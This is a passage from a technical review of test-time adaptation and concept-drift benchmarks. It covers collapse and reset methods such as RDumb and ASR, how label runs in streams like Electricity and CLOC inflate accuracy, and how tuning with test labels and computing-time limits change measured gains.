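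An operator might avoid such losses by switching adaptation off while the static network is still accurate, but would have to estimate its accuracy without labels. Press and colleagues estimate it by counting how many of 1,000 predictions change during adaptation, giving more weight to confident predictions. Their estimates were off by 5.75 points on average over 23 data sets. That may be good enough to detect a severe corruption but is too coarse to prevent a loss of one point.

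EATA did almost nothing beyond updating the statistics. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering of images. They set it to skip any image whose output had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of outputs, and a calculation that isn't in their paper suggests that this filter was responsible. With ten equally common classes, the running average gives each class a probability of about 0.1, and every possible output then has a similarity of at least 0.32. The filter would therefore reject nearly every image once the average had formed. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, a fully confident output has a similarity of about 0.03 and passes. EATA was probably inactive because the limit was suited to ImageNet, so this result is weak evidence of how a properly set EATA would perform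 on CIFAR-10-C.

Batch size also mattered. On six of the corruptions at two severities, Tent averaged 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but they allow fewer updates: ten thousand images give about 310 updates in batches of 32 and only 20 in batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha point out that their experiment can't separate these effects. With new statistics alone, which involves no learning steps, accuracy rose with every increase in batch size.

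They also ran a longer stream of 256 batches, cycling through six severe corruptions without a reset, and saw no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent scored 76.4% on it, compared with 74.4% the first time. A much longer run on this benchmark might not have shown a collapse either. *RDumb* reports that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million images, but did collapse on corrupted ImageNet photographs, so the stability may come from CIFAR-10-C's small images and ten classes rather than from Tent itself.

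### Seven and a half million images at constant difficulty

Researchers used to test for collapse on ImageNet by joining its 15 corruptions at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. On this stream ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the static network, and showed no sign of decline. But accuracy on such a stream rises and falls even for a static network, because some corruptions are much harder than others, and this makes a slow decline hard to see. The corruptions also change abruptly, whereas fog or dust on a lens may build up gradually.

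*RDumb* introduced a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions, to remove these problems. Each image receives two corruptions, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The researchers first measured how accurately a static ResNet-50 classified 5,000 photographs under each combination, which required 463 million corrupted images. They then planned a gradual change from one corruption to the next, weakening the old one or strengthening the new one at each step, in the order that kept the static network's accuracy as close as possible to a target. The targets were about 34% for the easy level, 17% for medium and 2% for hard.

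Each run contains 7.5 million images, and each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 of them. Every level has nine runs, one for each combination of the three step lengths and three orders of corruptions. Because the difficulty for the static ResNet-50 stays nearly constant, harder images can't explain a long decline in the adapting model's accuracy. But the images are random crops of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times in a run, usually under a different corruption.

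The same paper's reset baseline, RDumb, adapts with ETA and resets every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The researchers chose this interval using four corruptions held out of the main test. On those corruptions, intervals between 500 and 2,000 steps performed similarly. ETA needed about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, so most of each interval came after the model had adapted. The table gives average accuracies for a ResNet-50.

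| Method | Shorter benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium level, ETA averaged 1.1% accuracy, although it was the second-best method on the shorter benchmark. CoTTA also fell below the static network on every level, even though it uses a teacher and restores weights. In the paper's tests, which were designed for long streams, EATA and the RDumb baseline were the only learning methods that stayed above the static network throughout.

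Updating only the statistics never caused a collapse, because nothing carries over between batches, and it raised accuracy on the medium level by 10.6 points. RDumb's learning between resets added another 11.0 points. EATA, which could build on what it learned over the whole run, did 3.5 points worse than RDumb. On this stream, then, resetting the model every 1,000 steps helped more than what EATA retained for longer.

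When ETA ran without resets, its adjustable parameters grew steadily, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed. A penalty on large weights would therefore have taken effect too late.

The exact point of collapse also depends on the implementation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran many of these methods in one shared code base. ETA averaged 19.0% on the medium level, slightly above their static network's 16.9%, but its results varied widely between runs. On the hard level, EATA scored only 0.8%, compared with 8.7% in the earlier study. Both studies found a risk of collapse, but the rerun did not reproduce EATA's apparent safety on the hard level.

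### The same methods on a different network

The backbone, the trained network a method is applied to, can matter as much as the method. *RDumb* repeated the medium level with a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. The static transformer scored 42.0%. EATA, which had gained 18.1 points on the ResNet-50, lowered this score by 3.5 points to 38.5%, while the RDumb baseline raised it to 50.2%.

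The researchers tried to prevent the loss by strengthening EATA's penalty for moving away from the original parameters. Accuracy fell from 38.5% to 27.8% when they raised the penalty by half, and to 16.5% when they doubled it. This is surprising, because a penalty that stopped the parameters from changing at all would have left the transformer at 42.0%. The stronger penalty may have made each corrective step overshoot, but the published runs don't test this.

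The static transformer also beat the best adapted ResNet-50, by 42.0% to 38.9%. Replacing the static ResNet-50 with the static transformer would have gained 24.7 points, compared with 21.6 from adding RDumb to the ResNet-50. The transformer may cost more to run, and the benchmark's difficulty was tuned to the ResNet-50. Still, the comparison shows that a large gain over a weak static model doesn't establish that adaptation is the better choice.

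On the medium level, RDumb raised the accuracy of all nine networks by 3.3 to 21.6 points. The ResNets that weren't specially trained to handle corruption gained about 20 points each, while the three transformers gained 3 to 8. On the hard level, RDumb lowered the accuracy of one transformer, a Swin network, from 9.3% to 8.0%. Resetting the model every 1,000 steps can't guarantee a gain if adaptation can do harm within those steps.

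### Choosing when and what to reset

RDumb resets the network at a fixed interval, regardless of how well the network is doing. Lim and colleagues measured the effect by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten batches after it. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the network then needed about 214 batches to recover. On average, a reset therefore slightly reduced accuracy at first, but resets were still worthwhile because they prevented a later collapse.

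Lim and colleagues propose adaptive and selective reset (ASR), which chooses both the time of a reset and the layers it affects. To choose the time, ASR averages the network's raw class scores over a batch, turns the averages into probabilities p_c and computes

C_t = Σ p_c log p_c.

C_t is the negative entropy of the batch's average prediction. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9, when the average is spread evenly, to 0, when one class has all the probability. In the earlier example of two images, it is −0.69 for the network that predicts both classes and −0.056 for the one that predicts the same class twice. It can therefore separate two cases that Tent does not distinguish. ASR resets when C_t rises above its running average, which lets it tolerate data that always favour some classes.

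ASR resets layers from the output backwards, because earlier research found that learning from wrong labels damages the layers nearest the output first. The further C_t exceeds its average, the more layers ASR resets. For example, resetting half of a 15-layer network would restore the last eight layers. ASR also pulls important parameters towards an average of their past adapted values, so that a reset doesn't erase everything the network has learned. This pull is stronger when the adapting network's predictions differ more often from the original network's.

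The table compares ASR with fixed resets. Both start from ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing the original weights back into the adapted ones.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, static | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with RDumb | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B/16, static | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
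| ViT-B/16, ROID with RDumb | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ROID with ASR | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

The paper highlights a 44% relative improvement over RDumb on the hard level, which is an absolute gain of 6.8 points, from 15.4% to 22.2%. The gain is at most 2.8 points on the other two levels, and with the transformer it is at most 2.4 points on any level. The static transformer is no longer more accurate than the adapted ResNet-50 on the medium level, where the ResNet-50 reaches 42.8%, but it still is on the easy level.

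The gain from ASR is less clear at the hard level, because the papers report different baselines. Lim and colleagues report 14.8% for the static ViT-B/16, and *RDumb* reports 22.0%, although their figures for the medium level are nearly the same. The gain would be 13 points over the lower baseline and 6 over the higher one. At 22.0%, the static transformer would also match the best adapted ResNet-50.

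ASR isn't the best in every comparison. When Lim and colleagues started from EATA instead of ROID, ReservoirTTA, a method from 2025, beat ASR by about 1 point on both the easy and medium levels, but ASR was far better on the hard level. They chose ASR's settings on a small part of one hard split. ASR also took 60% longer per batch than RDumb.

An experiment that removed one part of ASR at a time suggests that its adaptive timing and its choice of which layers to reset both matter. On the hard level, the full method scored 21.4% in this experiment. The score fell to 17.2% when the researchers reset at fixed intervals of 20,000 steps, and to 16.0% when they kept the adaptive timing but reset all layers. Removing each of the other parts lowered the score by about one percentage point.

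Fixed resets may look better on the standard benchmark than they would elsewhere, because its corruptions change on a regular schedule. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly varying how long each corruption lasted. On the hard level, ROID then scored 16.0% with RDumb's fixed resets and 16.5% without them, while ASR scored 21.6%. In the matching runs on the regular schedule, RDumb's resets had improved ROID by 4.4 points, so their advantage depended on that schedule.

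A smaller study supports adaptive timing but not partial resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when the entropy of its predictions departs sharply from the recent average. On medium-level streams of one million images, full resets triggered this way averaged 44.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for resets on a fixed schedule and 16.8% for the static network. Most of the advantage over fixed resets came from the fastest-changing streams, where it was 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the slowest. Moving all parameters only halfway back to their original values was no better than the fixed schedule. The evidence is weak, since Mishra seems to have chosen the threshold for triggering a reset on the same benchmark, and the streams are much shorter than the original 7.5 million images.

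Partial resets did help when old conditions returned. Lim and colleagues cycled 20 times through four severe corruptions on which the static ResNet-50 averaged 3.1% accuracy. ROID scored about 36% on the first cycle with either kind of reset. By the twentieth cycle, it scored 43.0% with ASR but still only 35.8% with RDumb. With ASR, the network kept useful changes for much longer than one reset interval, unlike EATA on the constantly changing stream.

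The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet-D109, which contains pictures in different styles instead of artificial corruptions. Over 20 cycles through four styles, ASR's accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 46.3%, and it finished 0.7 points ahead of RDumb.

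## Can the order of the test data produce the gain?

The order of the test data can produce the gain if neighbouring items tend to share a label and the model learns each label soon after predicting it. For example, a stream might have two equally common classes, with each label matching the one before it with a probability of 0.85. A rule that ignores the input and repeats the last observed label would then be right 85% of the time. This rule, which data-stream researchers call the no-change baseline, would score only 50% if the labels were independent.

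An adapting model can benefit from such runs even if nobody designed it to copy labels, as long as it gives recent examples more weight than old ones, as most adapting models do. Suppose a static classifier can identify the class from the input for half of the items and guesses on the rest. It scores 50% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. An adapting model that repeats the latest label whenever the input is unclear scores 50% + 0.5 × 85% = 92.5%. It gains 17.5 points even though neither the inputs nor their relation to the labels has changed, and shuffling the items would remove that gain.

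In a test of adaptation to distribution shift, these runs are a benchmark artefact, meaning a property of the test data that raises a model's score even if the model lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Electricity prices

The best-known case is a data set of 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) reports that more than 40 experiments on concept drift had used these data by January 2013. Prices fall in 58% of the records, so always predicting a fall is 58% accurate. If each label were independent of the one before it, predicting a repeat of the last label would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It is right 85% of the time because rises and falls come in long runs.

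Žliobaitė then tested a deliberately useless adaptation mechanism. The program ignored the inputs, predicted the most common label since its last restart, and restarted at random. With no restarts, it always predicted a fall and scored 58%. Restarting after every record turned it into the no-change baseline, which scored 85%, and in between, accuracy rose with the number of restarts. Someone who saw only the accuracies might have concluded that the program was detecting drift well. If the labels had been independent of each other, frequent restarts would have lowered its accuracy from 58% towards 51%.

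Žliobaitė ran 11 learning classifiers on the data, and only two beat the 85.3% accuracy of the no-change baseline, which copies the previous label. They scored 88.6% and 86.7%. Of 17 accuracies collected from published papers, 11 were below the baseline.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* reports 85.33% accuracy for the no-change baseline and 81.23% for an adaptive naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes scores each class by how often it has appeared so far and how typical the input values are of that class. The adaptive version also monitors its error rate and rebuilds the classifier from recent examples when errors become significantly more common.

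Rebuilding a classifier can help even when there is no drift. The rebuilt classifier estimates class frequencies from a few recent records, so during a run of rising prices it favours another rise. Žliobaitė measured 74.2% accuracy for naive Bayes without drift detection, which suggests that detection adds about 7 points, although the figure with detection comes from a different paper. The random restarts show that a gain of this size doesn't require the detector to find real drift.

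Two other popular data sets have the same problem. Forest Covertype describes 581,012 patches of American forest, and its order probably follows their location, so consecutive patches often have the same type of trees. In Poker-hand, the task is to name the best combination in five cards. Hands from a shuffled deck are independent, and in the original file the no-change baseline scores 43%. But a version distributed with MOA, a widely used software package for data streams, has the hands in a different order, and the baseline scores about 75% on it. The review found no explanation for the reordering.

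### A score corrected for persistence

Since copying sets such a high bar, researchers can rescale accuracy so that copying scores zero:

(p − p_copy)/(1 − p_copy),

where p is the classifier's accuracy and p_copy that of the no-change baseline. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that makes half as many errors as copying scores 0.5. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms* calls this kind of correction Kappa-Temporal and credits it to Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*. Applying the formula to the accuracies in the review gives the following scores.

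| Data set | No-change baseline | Adaptive naive Bayes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% | −0.28 |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% | −1.43 |
| Poker-hand (reordered) | 74.51% | 61.96% | −0.49 |

All three scores are negative. On Forest Covertype, the classifier is right 88% of the time but makes about two and a half times as many errors as copying. The corrected score is also very sensitive on this dataset. Copying gets less than 5% of the items wrong, so one extra percentage point of accuracy would raise the score by 0.2.

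The correction does not remove the effect of label runs from the gain of one model over another. If an adapting model has accuracy a and its static counterpart has accuracy s, the difference between their corrected scores is

(a − p_copy)/(1 − p_copy) − (s − p_copy)/(1 − p_copy) = (a − s)/(1 − p_copy).

Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the accuracy of copying in the numerator, leaving the original gain on a different scale. On the electricity data, the 7-point gain from drift detection becomes 0.48. The corrected scores show that both versions of naive Bayes did worse than copying, but not how much of the 7 points came from runs. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2015) similarly warns that accuracy can be misleading for judging change detectors on such data, and recommends a combined measure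 that accounts for the dependence between labels.

The baseline also needs true labels, which many methods don't receive. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms* therefore considers both the baseline and the corrected score unsuitable for judging methods that adapt from inputs alone. A negative score for Tent, for example, would show only that it did worse than a rule that uses labels, which Tent doesn't receive. The review describes the correction as a way to reduce the effect of a fault in the data without fixing it.

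### A classifier that never sees the images

Label runs also affect much larger tests. Hammoud and colleagues studied two streams of photographs ordered by time. Continual Localization (CLOC) has 39 million photographs from Flickr, and the task is to identify which of about 700 regions each comes from. Continual Google Landmarks (CGLM) has about 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. Photographs of the same place often arrive together, probably because people upload several at once.

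The researchers built a classifier that receives no images and predicts the most common label among the last few items. On CLOC, it worked best with the last ten labels and reached 17% accuracy, compared with 2% for random predictions. On CGLM, it used only the last label and reached 50%, compared with 0.01% for random predictions.

A network that does see the images can pick up the same shortcut through its training examples. Hammoud and colleagues compared training on only the latest photographs with training on a random sample of all the earlier ones. On CGLM, networks trained on the latest photographs, including the landmark classifier described earlier, had an online accuracy of 78% to 82%, against 34% for a network trained on the random sample. On CLOC the figures were 24% to 27% and 14%. Judged by online accuracy, the usual measure, training on recent data looked like a much better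 way to adapt.

To remedy this, Hammoud and colleagues tested each network on photographs from slightly further in the future. After a network had learned from items 1 to t, they skipped the next S items, tested it on item t + 1 + S, and called the result near-future accuracy. In the two-class example from the start of this section, suppose each label depends only on the one before it. Copying the latest label is then 85% accurate for the next item, 58% for the fifth and 51% for the tenth, so a gap of ten items would remove almost all of the benefit of copying.

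For the photographs, the researchers chose the smallest gap at which the image-blind classifier did no better than random predictions. This was 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, less than 0.1% of either stream. Conditions have little time to change over such a short stretch, so a sharp fall in accuracy is more likely to come from the model no longer being able to exploit runs of the same label than from new drift.

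The ranking reversed on both streams. On CGLM, accuracy fell by about 70% for networks trained on the latest photographs, while those trained on the random sample scored about the same as before and finished well ahead. The highest near-future accuracies, 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC, came from a method developed for ordinary continual learning, not rapid adaptation. Retaining information from old photographs of a landmark apparently helped more with new ones than focusing on the most recent data.

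The right gap depends on the data. On the electricity stream, the correlation between labels peaks every 48 records, or 24 hours, because consumption follows a daily cycle. Testing exactly one day ahead would restore part of the advantage of copying earlier labels. A long gap can also be unfair to a method that adapts to real changes lasting only a few hundred items, because the conditions it has learned may have ended before the test.

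### When labels arrive late

Late labels leave a similar gap in practice. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* withheld the labels of each batch for 10, 50 or 100 batches, while the network still classified every new batch on arrival. The network's online accuracy on CLOC was 20.2% without a delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. Even without a delay, it was only about 3 points more accurate than Hammoud and colleagues' classifier, which does not use the images. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each increase in the delay on three streams.

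| Stream | From 0 to 10 batches | From 10 to 50 | From 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| CGLM | 7.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Satellite photographs | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The paper offers two explanations for these losses: the network lags behind the shift, and the labels arrive too late for it to exploit runs.

The gaps that Hammoud and colleagues measured help to tell these apart. On CGLM, a delay of 10 batches is 640 photographs, well beyond the 256 after which past labels no longer helped. Most of the accuracy loss came within this first step, as expected if label runs had produced much of the original accuracy. On CLOC, even a delay of 100 batches is only 12,800 photographs, fewer than the 16,384 needed for past labels to stop helping, and accuracy was still falling. The pattern fits label runs but doesn't prove that they caused the losses, because the network's training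 data also become more outdated as the delay grows.

Until labels arrive, the new images are the only up-to-date information, so the researchers tried several test-time adaptation methods, including Tent, EATA and CoTTA. They gave each method the same number of updates as a network trained only on the late labels. Even the best method did worse than that network on three of the four streams. On the fourth, a stream of yearbook portraits, it did better by up to 1.7 points. The researchers suspect that the methods failed because they rely on a well-trained network and enough data from stable conditions. Here the network was still learning, and only a few images were available from each new set of conditions.

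The researchers got better results by using the unlabelled images to choose which earlier labelled images to train on. They stored the labelled images and trained the network on those that most resembled the newest unlabelled ones and whose labels matched the network's current predictions. On CGLM, this recovered all of the accuracy lost to a delay of 10 batches and 87% of the accuracy lost to a delay of 100. On CLOC, it recovered 33% and 16%, and on the yearbook portraits, almost nothing.

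The gain on CGLM can't come from copying the latest true labels, because the network didn't have them. But runs of photographs of the same landmark may still have contributed. If the current batch shows one landmark several times, the method trains the network on older photographs of that landmark just before more new ones arrive. Leaving a gap between the last unlabelled image and the test image would show how much this matters.

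### Gases identified before their release

The order in which researchers record data can also reveal the correct answers, even without any labels from the test stream. The gas recordings audited in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* are an example. They cover 16 months and come from a wind tunnel with 72 sensors and ten gases. Warner and colleagues tested their network with context on a different set of recordings, which covers 36 months.

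Each of the 18,000 wind-tunnel recordings lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20 seconds. The times in the file names showed that the laboratory had recorded each gas in blocks, often weeks apart, although the description of the experiment could suggest a random order. The sensors drifted between blocks, so their signal before the gas entered indicated when a recording was made and therefore which gas would follow.

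To measure the effect, the auditors trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Using only the first tenth of a second of each recording, the classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, even though no gas was released until almost 20 seconds later. A random split makes this easy because nearly every test recording has neighbours from the same block in the training set.

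Subtracting each recording's first reading, a standard correction for slow drift, only partly solved the problem. Accuracy was then at chance at the start of the recording but clearly above chance after 5 seconds, still well before the release. The sensors also drift within a recording, and this short-term drift differed from block to block.

The auditors then looked for a part of the data less affected by this problem. They kept three gases that the laboratory had recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and used a group of sensors with less drift. With the first reading subtracted, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas release and then rose to slightly above 60%. This is much lower than the near-perfect scores on the full data, although three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. The position of the chosen sensors may explain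 part of the difference, since they were off to one side of the tunnel and probably met less gas.

Unlike runs of labels, this artefact also helps a static classifier, so it can raise or lower the measured gain. A method that tracks the state of the sensors might appear more accurate because that state indicates which block a sample came from, while a method that successfully removes drift might appear to do harm because it also removes that information. The auditors recommend varying the order of the gases, or recording each gas in several blocks and keeping the training and test blocks apart in time.

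The 36-month data may have a similar problem, but this is less clear. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms* points out that their order is unusual and poorly explained, and that the laboratory didn't intend them as a stream. Warner and colleagues at least avoided the random split by testing on later periods.

### When runs are worth using

Runs of identical labels also occur outside benchmarks. Electricity prices rise or fall for hours at a time, so a forecaster who knows the latest movement has good reason to use it. Bifet and colleagues, who showed that copying the previous label outperformed many leading classifiers, also proposed a wrapper that adds information about the order of the data, such as past labels, to a classifier's inputs. If labels arrive before the next prediction in practice, the extra accuracy is real and useful.

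The gain still doesn't show that the model has to adapt, because a static model can use the last label too. A direct test is to train a static model that receives the input x_t and the previous label y_{t−1}, keep its weights fixed, and compare it with an adapting model that receives the same information. In the invented example, the static model would also score 92.5%, and the adapting model's gain would fall from 17.5 points to zero. Any remaining gain would be much better evidence of adaptation to changed inputs, especially if it persisted with a gap longer than the runs.

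Another check is to shuffle the items within short blocks. If the blocks are somewhat longer than the runs, this breaks up the runs but leaves slower changes in place. Žliobaitė proposed controlled reorderings in 2014 to address a related problem. A single fixed order tests a model on only one arrangement of changes.

These tests should preserve slow changes in the class proportions. In the winter outbreak described at the start, pneumonia stays more common for weeks, and a model that raises its estimate accordingly has adapted to a real label shift. A run and a label shift differ partly in duration, so the right gap depends on how long labels take to arrive in the intended application. A hospital that confirms its diagnoses after two days would learn little from a test that reveals every label immediately.

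### What recent benchmarks do

Some recent work reports the copying baseline. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) compares its method with others on 24 streams, and includes the copying (no-change) baseline and a rule that predicts the most common class. The largest stream has 581,012 items, the same number as Forest Covertype, on which copying is 95% accurate.

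The baseline is especially relevant to their method, a decision tree that takes the age of its training examples into account. Wherever the time of arrival predicts the label better than any input, the tree discards older examples whose labels differ from those of the latest ones. It can therefore remove outdated examples in one region of the data and keep useful ones elsewhere. But during a long run of identical labels, the time of arrival predicts the label well even if nothing has drifted. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore include a setting that makes the tree slower to discard examples, partly because streams differ in how strongly neighbouring labels depend on each other.

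Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, report how often labels repeat in each of their streams. They propose MAGIC Net, a recurrent network that reads a sequence of recent inputs. When the task changes, it reuses frozen weights from earlier tasks and adds new ones if necessary. They compare it with an adaptive random forest (a collection of decision trees with their own drift detectors), run with and without past labels among its inputs.

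They score the methods with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement but not for runs of the same label. With two equally common classes, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the kappa for copying the previous label can be calculated from how often labels repeat. The table lists this calculated value, which is not in the paper, alongside the scores at the end of each task. The calculated values are approximate because the classes are not perfectly balanced.

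| Stream | Labels that repeat | Copying (calculated) | Forest | Forest with past labels | MAGIC Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86.74% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Weather | 71.34% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Air quality | 63.08% | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Household power | 51.34% | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

On the first three streams, the forest with past labels scored almost exactly what copying the last label would. Adding past labels more than doubled its kappa on the synthetic stream, but the forest probably learned little beyond repeating the last label. On the household data, where labels repeat only about half the time, past labels didn't help.

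MAGIC Net beat copying on every stream, so runs of identical labels alone can't explain its scores. Much of its lead over the forest seems to come from using past inputs, because the real-data tasks depend on how a measurement has changed between readings. A simpler recurrent network that also used past inputs and trained continuously, but had no special mechanism for drift, scored 0.81, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.70 on the four streams. MAGIC Net's drift mechanism therefore added between 0.01 and 0.08, with the smallest gain on the synthetic stream, where labels repeat most often. In these experiments, a simulated detector also caught every change of task without a false alarm. When it missed 30% of the changes, MAGIC Net's scores fell by about 0.01 on each stream.

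## How far do tuning, computing time and the starting model decide the result?

A static classifier has nothing to adjust during use, but an adapting one needs a step size and often thresholds, a batch size and a reset interval. It also needs time to compute its updates. Favourable settings, unlimited time or a weak starting model can each produce a gain that an operator wouldn't obtain in practice. When researchers removed these advantages, many gains from unlabelled data shrank to a few points and some became losses, but a few remained large.

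### Choosing settings without labels

Engineers normally choose a model's settings by trying several on labelled data that resemble the data it will be used on. Test-time adaptation is for use when such labels are unavailable.

Labelling only the start of the stream would be of limited help in choosing settings, because every update changes the network that handles the next batch. Suppose that large update steps give 62% accuracy over the first ten batches and small steps give 60%. The large steps then push the network towards collapse, and its accuracy over the next 90 batches averages 45%, compared with 61% for the small steps. Anyone who chose after ten batches would pick the large steps and average 46.7% over the whole stream instead of 60.9%. To find the better setting, they would have to run both over the whole stream and know all the labels.

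Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this dependence between batches in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, a benchmark of about ten methods. Tent, which makes predictions more confident, and a related method called SHOT were both very sensitive to their settings. The paper reports that even choosing settings with the true labels of each batch could fail over a stream, because the update that suits one batch may leave the network worse prepared for later ones.

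Changing a single setting can shift accuracy by several points. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) varied Tent's learning rate (the size of each update step) on four kinds of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 47.8%. The largest rate they tried gave the highest accuracy, so a larger one might have done better. But they reset the network before each corruption, and on a long stream without resets, a larger rate might make the network collapse sooner.

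Researchers have the labels for their benchmarks, so they can pick the setting that scores best on them, as Zheng and Paiva did with the gas sensors. That setting may also have scored best partly by chance. If ten settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten would look about 0.8 points better than it was. The static model has no settings to choose from, so this error always inflates the measured gain from adaptation.

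*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares settings chosen with and without labels side by side, which *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* does not. On corrupted photographs in 100 classes, a static network scored 53.6%. MEMO, which adapts to one image at a time by making predictions on altered copies of it more confident, reached 61.3% with the settings that did best on the test labels. With seven other ways of choosing the settings, it scored between 59.3% and 61.1%, so it kept at least 5.7 points of its 7.7-point gain.

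MEMO is easy to tune because it returns to the original network for every image, so a poor setting can't do lasting damage. Across the methods, the two most dependable rules for choosing settings without labels still fell well short of choosing with labels, and the ranking of the methods could change. Choosing the setting that produces the lowest entropy is risky because a collapsed network can have almost none, so the rule could select a setting that causes collapse.

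*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all settings on a few held-out corruptions, then using the same settings for tests on other data sets. This avoids using the test labels, but settings that suit one data set may not suit another, as EATA's inactivity on CIFAR-10-C suggested.

### When the data don't wait

In most tests, the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting to the previous one. A camera on a moving vehicle keeps producing images while the model adapts, so a slow method will miss some.

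Alfarra and colleagues therefore presented the data at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which the static network can classify them. If a method takes k times as long as the static network, with k rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt to only one batch in k. A network that makes no update classifies the other batches.

Suppose a static model scores 40% and an adapting one scores 55% but takes twice as long. The adapting model therefore serves only half of the batches and the static model serves the rest, so together they score 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 40% = 47.5%. The gain falls from 15 points to 7.5. In general, if the adapting model takes k times as long as the static one, a gain of G points falls to G/k.

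This formula closely matches the results for methods that leave no lasting change in the network. MEMO took 54 times as long as the static network, and its gain on corrupted ImageNet photographs fell from 5.7 points to 0.1. DDA, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each photograph before classification, took 810 times as long, and its gain of 17.6 points disappeared.

Tent kept 20.4 points of its 24.7-point accuracy gain when it adapted to only one batch in three. It lost much less than the formula predicts because the most recently updated network, not the original one, classified the skipped batches. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on the most severe corruptions, converted from the published error rates.

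| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed | Gain at constant speed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 18.0% | 18.0% | |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 31.5% | 13.5 |
| SHOT | 40.1% | 40.9% | 22.9 |
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.4% | 20.4 |
| SAR | 43.8% | 36.6% | 18.6 |
| CoTTA | 38.5% | 32.0% | 14.0 |
| EATA | 48.0% | 44.4% | 26.4 |
| MEMO | 23.7% | 18.1% | 0.1 |
| DDA | 35.6% | 18.0% | 0.0 |

EATA's gain of 26.4 points shows that a time limit need not remove the benefit of adaptation. EATA uses the network's ordinary output to decide which images to skip, so skipping saves time. SAR, a 2023 method that also rejects some images, must first compute how each image would change the weights, which is the slow part of adaptation. SAR was more accurate than SHOT, a 2020 method, when the stream paused for each method to adapt, but less accurate when images kept arriving.

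The gain also appeared on other shifts, though it was smaller. At constant speed, EATA gained 6.7 points on cartoons, paintings and other renderings of ImageNet objects, and 10.8 on corruptions that account for scene depth. On those corruptions, CoTTA was 1.7 points less accurate than the static network. EATA assumes some access to the original training data, which an operator may not have.

RoTTA showed a much larger reversal. It is designed for streams in which both the corruption and the mix of classes change, and it learns from a store of recent images. On small corrupted photographs, the static network scored 56.5%. RoTTA scored 73.5% when the stream paused for it to adapt, but 51.0% when images arrived at a constant speed. Alfarra and colleagues explain that a slow method stores fewer and less varied images, which make poor training material.

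Missing batches can even help. When all the corruptions followed one another without a reset, SHOT and Tent got worse over the stream if they adapted to every batch, and adapting to fewer batches reduced the damage. The time limit had partly the same effect as a smaller learning rate or a reset, so an improvement under the limit doesn't show that the method itself is robust.

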